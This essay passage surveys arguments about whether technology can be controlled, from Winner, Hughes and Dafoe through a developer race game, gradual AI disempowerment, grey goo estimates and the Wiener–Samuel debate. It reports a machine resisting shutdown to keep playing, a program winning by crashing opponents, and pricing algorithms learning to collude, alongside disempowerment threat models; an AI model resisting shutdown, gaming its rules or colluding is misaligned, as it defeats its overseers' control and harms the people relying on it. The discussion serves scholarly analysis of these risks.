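Winner's other explanation is that people may lose the wish to turn back. He used the term "reverse adaptation" for the way people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. For example, the College Board, which runs entrance examinations for American universities, used multiple-choice tests that a computer could score but that could not measure how well a student wrote. The tests were supposed to measure education, but schools began to teach whatever the tests measured. Pupils spent much of their last school year practising for them, and by the 1970s there was concern that basic writing skills were getting worse. An official of the testing organisation reported that teachers were saying they would not require writing of their students if the Board did not require it.

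The Board added an essay to its main test in 2005, which shows that people could correct the problem once they noticed it. The Board dropped the essay in 2021.

Winner thought large organisations adapt ends to means on a larger scale. They have costly equipment and trained staff that they don't want to leave idle, so they try to control anything that might take their work away. They sign long contracts, lobby their regulators, advertise to create demand, and warn of shortages or threats that call for more of what they supply. After putting men on the moon, NASA, the American space agency, proposed a space shuttle, new aircraft, missions to Mars and colonies in space. Winner thought the underlying argument was always that nobody should break up the team, and that the system should be given something to do, whatever it was.

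He often wrote that a "system" seeks or decides something, and Johnson and Verdicchio's complaint that such talk hides the people involved applies to him. But his argument can be restated in terms of people. Another head of NASA would have had the same staff to keep employed and the same contractors to satisfy, so a change of leader would probably have made little difference.

The historical record fits Winner's argument less well. Congress cut NASA's share of federal spending from more than 4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent in 1975. In 1971 it stopped funding a supersonic airliner, one of the similar cases Winner listed. Organisations do look for reasons to continue, but their funders can refuse to keep paying for them.

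### Momentum, and a writer who welcomes it

The historian Thomas Hughes found a similar pattern in the German chemical industry. Before the First World War the company BASF had learned to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure, and during the war it used the process to supply the army with explosives. After the war the company still had engineers and equipment suited to high-pressure chemistry, and it used them to make methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol cost much more than imported petrol. In December 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, signed an agreement under which the Nazi government guaranteed a price for the petrol. Hughes thought the company's earlier commitment to the technology helped explain the agreement.

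Hughes called this commitment momentum, and meant it as an alternative to determinism. Society can shape a young technology fairly easily. As it acquires its own investors, specialists and laws, it becomes harder to redirect and begins to shape society in turn. In *Networks of Power* (1983), Hughes compared the early electricity supply of Chicago, Berlin and London. One large company came to dominate Chicago, while London's local authorities guarded their independence, leaving the city with dozens of small suppliers. Politics kept London from the more efficient arrangement for decades, until Parliament created a board in 1926 to build a national grid.

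Kevin Kelly, who helped found Wired, which published Joy's essay, accepts much of this picture and likes it. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he called the whole interconnected system of technology the "technium" and treated it as an extension of life, with tendencies of its own. He argued that inventions arrive when the ones they depend on are in place, which is why several people often make the same one at about the same time. Kelly agreed with much of Kaczynski's description of technology but thought that the technium gives people more choices than it takes away. He believed that people cannot prevent a major invention but can influence what it becomes.

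The biologist Jerry Coyne dismissed this as "neo-mystical progressivism", and talk of what technology wants does suggest a purpose that nobody has found. Simultaneous invention does happen. For example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Such cases are evidence that somebody will soon invent a thing once it is possible, but weaker evidence that everybody must then use it.

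### Dafoe's mechanism

Competition could force them to use it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, described this mechanism in a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*, and called it "military-economic adaptationism". Some technologies make the societies that adopt them richer or stronger in war. Those societies conquer the others, outgrow them or frighten them into imitation. Eventually, most remaining societies have adopted the technology and whatever institutions it requires, even if few people wanted that.

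Japan illustrates this. Its rulers severely restricted contact with foreigners for more than two centuries, and they could largely ignore Europe's industrial machinery while no strong rival came near. American steam warships arrived in 1853. Within 15 years the old government had fallen, and in 1905 Japan's modern navy destroyed a Russian fleet. The Japanese made choices throughout this period and fought a civil war over them, but few of the options open to them would have kept the country independent.

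This is a better argument than Ellul's because it includes the conditions under which it should fail. Selection works only where competition is strong, the technology gives a real advantage, and the losers have time to disappear or copy the winners. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent, which suggests that competition between neighbours can be weak. Selection also favours power rather than welfare, so a technology that makes everyone poorer or less safe can still spread if those who refuse it do even worse.

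### Two developers who would both rather slow down

A small game shows how people can choose freely and still get an outcome none of them wants. Two developers, A and B, are working on a powerful and risky technology, and each can slow down or race. The table lists invented scores for how good each outcome is for each developer, with A's score first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
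| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. They do this without being forced to and without misunderstanding the situation. Replacing A's chief executive with a more cautious person would help only if that person accepted a score of 1.

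Changing the game does help. If an authority fines any developer that races by more than 1 point, slowing down becomes the better choice in every case. Repetition can also work. Suppose that the two face the same choice every year, and that each slows down until the other breaks the agreement, then races for ever. Let $\delta$ be the value of a point next year compared with a point now. Keeping the agreement is worth more than breaking it if

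$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} > 4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{which means}\quad \delta > \frac{1}{2}$$

Patient developers could therefore hold back even with no authority over them, provided each can see what the other is doing. The agreement fails if a one-year lead is enough to win permanently, because the loser would have no later round in which to punish the winner.

The danger of the technology matters too. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a chance $d$ of a disaster that leaves both developers with nothing. Racing while the other slows down is now worth $4(1-d)$, which is less than 3 if $d$ is greater than one quarter. A developer who believes the risk is this high and expects the other to slow down does best to slow down too. But if the other races, the disaster may come either way, and racing still beats slowing down by $2(1-d)$ to $1-d$. Both slowing down and both racing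 are now stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends largely on what each developer expects the other to do.

So competition defeats restraint only sometimes, when the rewards of getting ahead are large, the shared danger seems small and nobody can enforce an agreement.

### Gradual disempowerment

The current form of the drift argument applies this reasoning to a whole society. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, as people lose their influence over the economy, culture and government. They argue that existing trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a hostile machine or any single transformative advance.

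Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do more of this work, institutions will need people less, and people will lose leverage they may never have had to think about. A strike can bring a country to a halt if the strikers produce nine tenths of its goods, but hardly anyone would notice if they produced a hundredth. Losing influence in one area also makes the losses in others worse. A government that gets its money from a few AI companies, as some governments now get theirs from oil, has less reason to listen to voters who complain about those companies.

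Competition discourages anyone from stopping this. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply loses business, and a country that requires its firms to do so may fall behind its rivals.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, includes a simplified version of this scenario. Capable AI comes into wide use, and people lose the jobs that paid for their basic needs and can no longer afford to live. The paper classifies the harm as unintentional and caused by many agents. It places much of the remedy in how society adopts AI and whether society provides for people.

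*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while firms and armies still needed people, people would keep most of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore depends on continued progress, though it doesn't require a sudden leap.

It is also doubtful that people have influence only because institutions need their work. Most pensioners do not work or serve in armies, yet many democracies treat them rather well because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live under institutions that developed when governments depended on their citizens, and that nobody knows how long voting rights would matter if that dependence ended. No society has been in that situation, so both positions are guesses.

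A slow process should give people time to react, but that time helps only if they use it while they still have the power to act. Winner's point about barn doors is that people tend to organise after the loss, and here the loss would include the means of organising effectively. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not treat this loss as inevitable, and calls for research, regulation and international coordination to strengthen human influence before it fades.

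### The bicycle and the objection from choice

Sociologists known as social constructivists reject the idea that technology sets its own course. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made this case in 1984 with the history of the bicycle. People at the time could not have known that the early high-wheeled bicycle would later look like a clumsy step toward the modern one. Young athletic men liked it because it was fast and dangerous, while women and older riders considered it unsafe. Makers tried many designs for these groups, and the low bicycle with two equal wheels and air-filled tyres took about 19 years to become standard. Pinch and Bijker concluded that a design succeeds because the relevant groups come to agree on what problem it should solve, not because it is inherently the best.

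This is strong evidence against any claim that each technology has only one possible form. It fits Brown and Duguid's idea of coevolution, and it gives reformers a reason to get involved while a design is still unsettled. But the story of the tyre also shows how competition can limit people's choices. At first, many riders saw the air-filled tyre as an ugly way to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists did not think they needed it. Once cyclists who used it began winning races, the others soon wanted it too, because anyone who hoped to win had little choice but to use it.

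Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, responded to the broader claim that what matters is the society around a technology. Winner called this claim a needed corrective to naive determinism, but argued that, taken literally, it would mean that technical things do not matter at all and that finding the powerful people behind a machine leaves nothing more to explain.

The two sides are often discussing different scales, so both can be right. Constructivists usually study how one design won over a few years, while Dafoe was explaining what happens to whole societies over a much longer period. London's authorities chose their small power companies, for example, but London still joined the national grid. Winner made a similar point about the wreck of a badly built oil tanker. It resulted from decades of people's decisions about ships, companies and laws, but it would be odd to say that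 we chose it. The payoff table is a more exact example, because each developer freely chooses its own action, but neither chooses the outcome that their actions produce together.

Constructivists also object on political grounds that belief in determinism discourages people from trying to govern technology. Dotson (2015) describes determinism's antidemocratic slant as well recognised among scholars of technology, and is interested in how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observe that the belief has real consequences when influential people hold it, whether or not it is true.

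The game with a shared danger shows how that could happen. When the risk is high enough, two developers will both hold back if they expect restraint from each other, but both will race if they are convinced that the race is inevitable. If they race, each will have good evidence that the other was never going to stop.

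## What became of self-replicating nanotechnology

Joy, Kurzweil and Drexler all expected somebody to build molecular assemblers, but as of 2026 nobody has. If that is because people heeded Joy's warning, it supports Brown and Duguid's trust in society. If it is because engineers found a safer design, it supports Kurzweil's trust in engineering. If nobody could have built assemblers anyway, their absence is very little evidence about whether people can control advanced technologies.

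### Drexler's calculation

Drexler estimated how fast an assembler might copy itself in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of replicator designs, quotes the passage. He put all the parts, including a simple computer, at under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. At a million atoms a second, the machine would need 1,000 seconds to build a copy, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

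Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds. One machine working alone would make 36 copies in that time, but the copies make copies too, so the population doubles 36 times:

$$2^{36} \approx 69 \text{ billion}$$

If the machines consist mainly of carbon, all 69 billion together weigh little more than a milligram. Replicating at the same rate, they would weigh a tonne after 18 hours and more than the Earth after 38.

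Drexler's machine floated in a bottle of chemicals, and he pointed out that the bottle would run dry long before then. Another passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* likewise puts the replicators in a special chemical bath that supplies their fuel and raw materials. Such a machine stops working outside its bath. Grey goo would have to feed on wood, leaves and flesh, so it would be much harder to design.

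### What would slow grey goo down

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first careful estimate of how fast such a machine could spread. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), written in the weeks after Joy's essay, describes a hypothetical replicator of 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. If nothing stopped it, it could turn all the carbon in living things into copies of itself in about two hours.

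Several things would hold back self-replicating nanomachines. Replicators drifting on a wind of 10 metres a second would need nearly a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, although an attacker who released them at 10,000 sites could cut this to six hours. The designs that Freitas examined also contained far more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Energy might also run short, because diamond stores more energy than the biological material it would be made from.

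The tightest limit is waste heat. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 million joules. Let $M$ be the mass of all living things, about $5 \times 10^{15}$ kg, and $E$ the heat released per kilogram. If the Earth warms to a temperature $T$, it radiates more heat, $P_{\text{out}}(T)$, than it absorbs from the sun, $P_{\text{sun}}$, and the replicators can work only as fast as the difference carries their heat away:

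$$t = \frac{M E}{P_{\text{out}}(T) - P_{\text{sun}}}$$

For a warming of 4°C the difference is about $10^{16}$ watts, so the process takes about $5 \times 10^7$ seconds, or 20 months. Faster replicators would make the planet hotter, and people would notice them sooner.

This result depends heavily on how much heat the process is assumed to release. Drexler thought an extremely efficient process might release only a thousandth as much, which would shorten the 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas replied that nobody had a design anywhere near that efficient, and that early machines were unlikely to be much more efficient than living cells, which have had billions of years to improve.

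His most alarming case is "gray dust", a replicator that floats in the air, takes its carbon from carbon dioxide and runs on sunlight. If it copies itself with a time constant $\tau$ of 2,750 seconds, and people first notice it when it has reached a fraction $f$ of the amount that would block out the sun, they have

$$t_{\text{warning}} = \tau \ln(1/f)$$

to respond. Instruments of the time could detect a 1 percent change in sunlight, which would give about 3.5 hours. Better instruments help surprisingly little. Freitas thought that dust monitors might one day detect the swarm at a hundred-millionth of its full size, but by the same formula even that gives only 14 hours.

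Freitas nevertheless concluded that every scenario he examined seemed to allow early detection and an effective defence. He proposed fighting the dust with robots that cannot copy themselves, stationed at a million sites, with nets that could sieve the whole atmosphere in a day. They could catch up because the dust stops growing exponentially once it blocks its own sunlight. But somebody would have to build this fleet beforehand, with technology as advanced as the attacker's. His figures therefore support Drexler's 1986 warning that dangerous replicators could be unstoppable if people made no preparation.

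Freitas worried much less about an accident. He thought a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would take long and deliberate effort to design, and was highly unlikely to arise by mistake. He still recommended an immediate international moratorium on building foraging replicators out of non-biological parts, along with satellites to look for unexplained hot spots. The proposed moratorium was close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment and much narrower than Joy's.

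A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* objected that Freitas's paper could be right in every detail without showing that there was a safe path to nanotechnology. The participant argued that armies would use the technology to build better fighter aircraft and mass-produce nuclear weapons long before anyone could spread replicators through the biosphere.

### Smalley and Drexler

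Freitas assumed that assemblers could exist. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, disputed this in a 2001 article for Scientific American. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need many fingers to control them all. The fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger and the machine could not release it in the right place.

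Drexler answered in an open letter, which the magazine Chemical & Engineering News printed with three further letters between the two men. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position. The atoms in each molecule would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines of living cells, do precise chemistry without fingers.

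Smalley objected that known enzymes work in water and cannot make anything that is unstable in it, which rules out silicon crystals, steel, and most of the materials of modern technology. A replicator that relied on these enzymes would be a form of life, with "a long list of vulnerabilities and limitations", while one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

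Drexler denied that he had to choose. In his scheme, conveyors and positioning devices, rather than a liquid, bring the molecules together, which prevents most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

Smalley's objection about fingers fails because it attacks a machine that Drexler had not proposed. His later objection is better. He asked which chemical reactions would be used, and in the letters Drexler offered general principles and referred him to a book of calculations. But chemists' failure to find a method does not show that there is none. Although a commentary in The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since he set out his ideas in detail,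 nobody had built one of his assemblers in that time.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo took a position between these two. He suggested that diamond-like parts might leave a designer so few options that no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms could copy itself in practice, even if no law of physics forbids it. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, he also observed that bacteria copy themselves quickly because other organisms supply much of what they need, while lichens, which may be the simplest self-sufficient replicators, grow slowly. If replicators in general must give up speed to become self-sufficient, a machine that consumes everything and doubles within minutes is implausible. This is a more direct objection to grey goo than anything Smalley wrote, though Szabo said only that the tradeoff was probably a general rule.

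Both men were concerned with research funding. Smalley had campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme and feared that frightening scenarios would weaken public support for it. Drexler wanted a coordinated effort to develop assemblers, and said that failing to make such an effort would amount to unilateral disarmament. In the last letter, Smalley told Drexler that he and people around him had "scared our children". Smalley had read the 30 best essays by Houston schoolchildren on why they were "nanogeeks". Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried.

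### Factories that stay where they are

By then Drexler had stopped defending a self-replicating machine kept in a container. In his second letter he described desktop factories that would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, developed the point in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing".

Their argument starts from what made self-replication attractive. A factory that can build another factory doubles its owner's productive capacity, and the two factories can double it again. The factory as a whole must be able to produce a second one, but no small part of it has to survive alone, just as a lathe can help make another lathe without being able to replicate by itself. The molecular arms can sit on a fixed frame, receive refined chemicals through a pipe and take their instructions from an outside computer.

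Phoenix and Drexler argued that such a factory could not move about, live off natural resources or gradually mutate. It would also be a better product than a free-living replicator, which has to carry its own instructions and find its own food. They concluded that nobody needed to build a free-living replicator and that governments should prohibit building one. They admitted that somebody could still do it, though it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to, but they worried more about the ordinary weapons that nanofactories could make in large numbers.

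This answers the fear of an accident well, because it removes the ordinary commercial reason for building the dangerous version. Like Kurzweil's built-in limits, it offers much less protection against an attacker. The factory was also as hypothetical as the replicator it was meant to replace.

### What the official reviews found

British scientists had to respond to the grey goo scenario after Prince Charles spoke about nanotechnology in 2003. Banner headlines about replicating robots followed, as a member of the working group for a joint study by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recalled in Physics World. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at a workshop for the study thought self-replicating nanorobots were likely to be physically impossible.

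The working group's final report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), appeared in July. The group had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or companies. According to the report, the immediate need was research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, which manufacturers were already making. Two weeks later, Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) similarly called visions of grey goo "probably wide of the mark".

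In the United States, a law of December 2003 called for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could work as a way of manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules jostle at random until they settle into a stable arrangement. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found that this was feasible for materials and simple devices. It would not be enough for very complex objects, because simple self-assembly has no way of correcting errors. If each of $n$ steps goes wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the share of flawless products is about

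$$e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

Drexler's replicator had a billion atoms. With one error per billion steps, 37 percent of the copies would be flawless, but with one per million, each copy would have about a thousand faults. To limit errors, Drexler proposed holding the molecules in position instead of letting them jostle, and the committee also considered whether that could work.

The committee declined to say whether it could. Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but hardly anyone had tested the main ideas experimentally. The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". A computer model can show that a structure would be stable, but not how to make it, and the tools to make these structures did not exist. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and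 to studies of space elevators. The comparison is apt, since rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper and nobody has yet built a space elevator.

The American committee was less dismissive than Smalley, but it gave Drexler little encouragement. It recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations.

### Joy's forecast after 20 years

Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely "within the next 20 years", or by 2020. He also expected molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit parts, to become hugely profitable within a decade and draw money into the rest of nanotechnology. Instead, chip makers kept investing in making silicon circuits smaller.

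Molecular engineering has nonetheless advanced considerably. The National Research Council had described a slow technique in which researchers cover silicon with hydrogen, remove single hydrogen atoms with the tip of a scanning microscope and put phosphorus atoms in the gaps. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported making an 11-qubit quantum processor with this technique. The technique is precise almost to the atom, but a laboratory makes such devices one at a time.

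In 2017 a group in New York came closer to self-replication. They built small rafts from folded DNA and got a pattern of rafts to copy itself, producing more than 7 million copies in 24 cycles. Perfect doubling would have given nearly 17 million. The researchers had to supply ready-made rafts and change the temperature and ultraviolet light in every cycle, so this replicator depended even more on its surroundings than Drexler's machine in a bottle did.

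The greatest progress has been with proteins. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new ones by computer, and in 2025 researchers in California reported using an AI model to write the genomes of working viruses that are harmless to people. Both Smalley and Drexler could claim these results, Smalley because they depend on chemistry in water, and Drexler because his 2003 letters named protein engineering as one of the first steps towards a nanofactory.

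In 2026 no laboratory has an assembler of the kind Drexler described, a machine that can build a wide range of structures molecule by molecule, let alone one that can copy itself. Joy was wrong about the date, and Brown and Duguid correctly thought that useful molecular machines were decades away.

### Nordmann and Roache on speculation

In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised ethicists for a leap like the ones Brown and Duguid had found in Joy's essay. His article "If and Then" described a common pattern of argument. A writer begins by saying that *if* a certain technology arrives, *then* we shall face some grave question. By the end of the discussion the "if" has dropped out, and the question seems to demand an answer now. Nordmann's main examples were brain implants and other human enhancements, but the pattern also fits grey goo. It may be true that an all-consuming replicator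 would endanger life on Earth if somebody built one, but it does not follow that nanotechnology endangers life on Earth, which is roughly what Smalley's essay writers had come to believe.

Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is scarce. Philosophers who spend it on imaginary machines have less left for what laboratories are actually doing.

Rebecca Roache, then a philosopher at Oxford, replied in 2008 in "Ethics, Speculation, and Values". She agreed that ethicists should choose carefully what to focus on but denied that they should do so by avoiding speculation. If they waited until a technology was certain, she argued, scientists would have to develop it without ethical guidance. She thought ethicists should focus on whatever would let them protect or create the most value, which might be a remote possibility.

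Her point is easier to assess as a rough product. Let $p$ be the probability that a danger is real, $L$ the loss if it is, and $r$ the fraction of that loss that an hour of work would prevent. The hour is worth

$$p \times r \times L$$

Nordmann was right that people let $p$ creep up towards 1 without noticing, but Roache was right that a small $p$ does not settle the matter, because $L$ may be enormous. For grey goo, $r$ is the strongest reason not to spend much time on the problem, because it is hard to do anything useful about the dangers of an assembler while nobody knows how one would work. There are exceptions, such as the moratorium that Freitas wanted, which would have imposed very little burden because nobody was building the machines it covered.

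The fear that speculation would crowd out attention to real hazards was partly mistaken. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* found that broad consensus seemed to be forming on only one nanotechnology issue, the need to investigate the safety of nanoparticles. Environmental and consumer groups worried about the harm nanoparticles might do, while business leaders worried that the public would reject nanotechnology as Europeans had rejected genetically engineered food.

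### Why the danger receded

Many people warned about self-replicating nanotechnology. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) credits Joy with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, but governments kept funding the field. The warnings before Y2K led programmers to repair software that would have failed, but no one is known to have abandoned a working project to build a free-living replicator, because nobody had one.

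Warnings about grey goo may have slowed work on assemblers indirectly, by giving scientists a reason to disown them. Smalley tried to protect nanotechnology from frightening stories by telling people that assemblers were impossible, and Drexler complained that this belief had held back American work on them. But the effect was probably small, because Japan, China and the European countries also had large nanotechnology programmes, and none of them produced an assembler either.

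Joy's essay could not have caused the change of design, because Drexler had already described desktop factories in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. His own 1986 warning could have influenced him, though the factory also had the practical advantages that he and Phoenix described. If somebody builds assemblers one day, the factory design should make an accident much less likely. It has not prevented one so far, because neither kind of machine exists.

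The remaining explanation, that an assembler is hard to build at all, is the best of the three. Nobody has proved that an assembler is impossible, and the National Research Council was right to leave the question open. But the research that Joy expected to produce assemblers went in more rewarding directions, and the danger receded because the breakthrough did not come. Society and its engineers never had to control a self-replicating nanomachine, so the case gives little support to those who trust them to do so. It does count against Joy's assumption that companies seeking profit would soon make such machines possible.

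## Whether developers can foresee what learning machines do

Unlike assemblers, learning machines have been built, and two experts on them were arguing over control in *Science* 40 years before Joy's essay. One was Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He thought that machines could exceed their designers' limitations, and that this could make them both effective and dangerous.

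### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers. It judged a position by weighting several factors, such as how many pieces each side had and how freely they could move. From time to time it stopped playing, calculated which weights were most closely associated with winning, and resumed with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

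Norbert Wiener allowed that we may eventually be able to understand any machine we make, but he worried that this understanding would come late. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. An off switch is useless to someone who does not know when to press it. For example, a bottle factory set to maximise production might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

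His most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch missiles. It could not practise on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might follow a strategy that counted as a win under those rules but destroyed the country.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in Science that September. According to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from the odd malfunction, produces nothing that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He held this view for the rest of his career. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's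 fears "largely unjustified" and accused his followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

Samuel's own description of the program, however, supports Wiener. In the abstract of his technical paper, Samuel wrote that he gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors that might matter, without knowing their correct weights. He did not even know whether each factor was good or bad for the player. The program worked this out, so it produced knowledge of how to play well that nobody had put in, although the aim of winning came from Samuel.

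Samuel may also have conceded more than he meant to with the phrase "subsidiary intentions." Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off so that it can keep playing, and that is a subsidiary intention nobody chose.

The program beat its author, but it was not a strong player and was a modest achievement by later standards. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls it monumental for its day but adds that it never lived up to its billing.

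### The next move and the kind of move

Samuel could not predict his program's next move. If he could have, he would have played as well as it did. But he could be sure that it would be a legal move in checkers, because he had written the part of the program that listed the legal moves, and learning affected only the choice among them. Let $L(b)$ be the set of legal moves in position $b$, $f_i$ the factors and $w_i$ their weights. Leaving out the moves it looked ahead, the program chose

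$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in L(b)} \sum_i w_i\, f_i(b_m)$$

where $b_m$ is the position after move $m$. Training changes $w$ but leaves $L$ alone. Samuel could therefore be quite ignorant of what his program would do next and still know what kind of thing it would do.

That confidence depends on the designer having drawn the boundary in the right place. Joel Lehman and colleagues, who collected surprising results from programs that evolve by trial and error, describe a 1997 contest in a Texas university class. The programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One of them began placing its marks extremely far away. When its opponents tried to expand their record of the board to include the distant square, they ran out of memory, crashed and lost the game. The students had expected surprising moves, but nobody had considered that a program could win by crashing its opponent.

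For a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, $L$ contains every possible text. Proof-based checks are of little use with a list that long, so developers have to rely mainly on how they trained the model and how it behaves in tests to judge what kind of thing it will do.

Tests give less assurance than people may expect. If a model gives harmful answers at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls below 5 percent only if

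$$p > 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 240 clean answers, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. At that rate, a product that gives a million answers a day would give about 12,000 harmful ones. This limit holds only if the tests resemble what users will ask, and developers are unlikely to test for behaviour they do not expect.

### The forecasts of 2000

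Brown and Duguid did not worry much about such machines because the machines of their day could barely learn. Without learning, they wrote, common sense would lie beyond robots "for a long time to come". They expected artificial life to remain a metaphor for society more than a threat to it, at least until machines could debate, reach an agreement, form a choir or engineer a cartel among themselves. They also cited a poll of experts at a robotics conference at MIT in 2000, who collectively gave a rating of zero, on a scale of zero to five, to the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings.

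Several items on their list have since come true, at least in part. In 2019 IBM's Project Debater lost a live debate to a champion debater. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, was more persuasive than its human opponent 64 percent of the time when given a few facts about that person, not counting debates where the two were equally persuasive. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players must make and break alliances. It negotiated with people in English and scored more than twice the human average.

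Brown and Duguid had named cartels as one of the achievements of human social life, but programs much simpler than any chatbot have since formed something very like one. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs had no way to communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. They still learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a price cut with a temporary price war.

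The comparison with a five-year-old has proved more accurate than the rest of the forecast. Language models have far larger vocabularies and more general knowledge than a child, but they learn much less efficiently. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion word fragments, hundreds of thousands of times what a five-year-old has heard.

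Robots' physical skills have also lagged behind. Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easier to give a computer an adult's score on an intelligence test than a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. Brown and Duguid joked that the shape-changing robots at Brown's laboratory were far from good "free-form dancing partners". Humanoid robots danced on Chinese television in January 2025, but they followed choreography. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

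Joy expected that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and he thought this would make an intelligent robot possible. The first prediction came true early, if one counts the fast, low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. A good personal computer in 2000 did very roughly a billion calculations a second, and a single Nvidia H100 chip, on sale since 2022, does nearly a million billion. Nobody has built the robot he had in mind, which would think as well as a person and make improved copies of itself. He may still be right, since 2030 is more than three years away.

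Joy reasoned from computing power to intelligence, the sort of leap that Brown and Duguid warned about. But he came closer to being right about language than they did. They judged what machines would do by what existing machines could do, and Wiener had once made the same mistake. Samuel recalled that in the early 1950s Wiener did not think machines would soon turn speech into writing or translate between languages without human help.

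### The responsibility gap

If even experts misjudge what learning machines will do, it is unclear who should be held responsible for the results. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised this problem in his 2004 article "The responsibility gap". We usually blame people only for what they could control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act otherwise. The maker of an ordinary machine is responsible for faults in its design, and the operator for misusing it.

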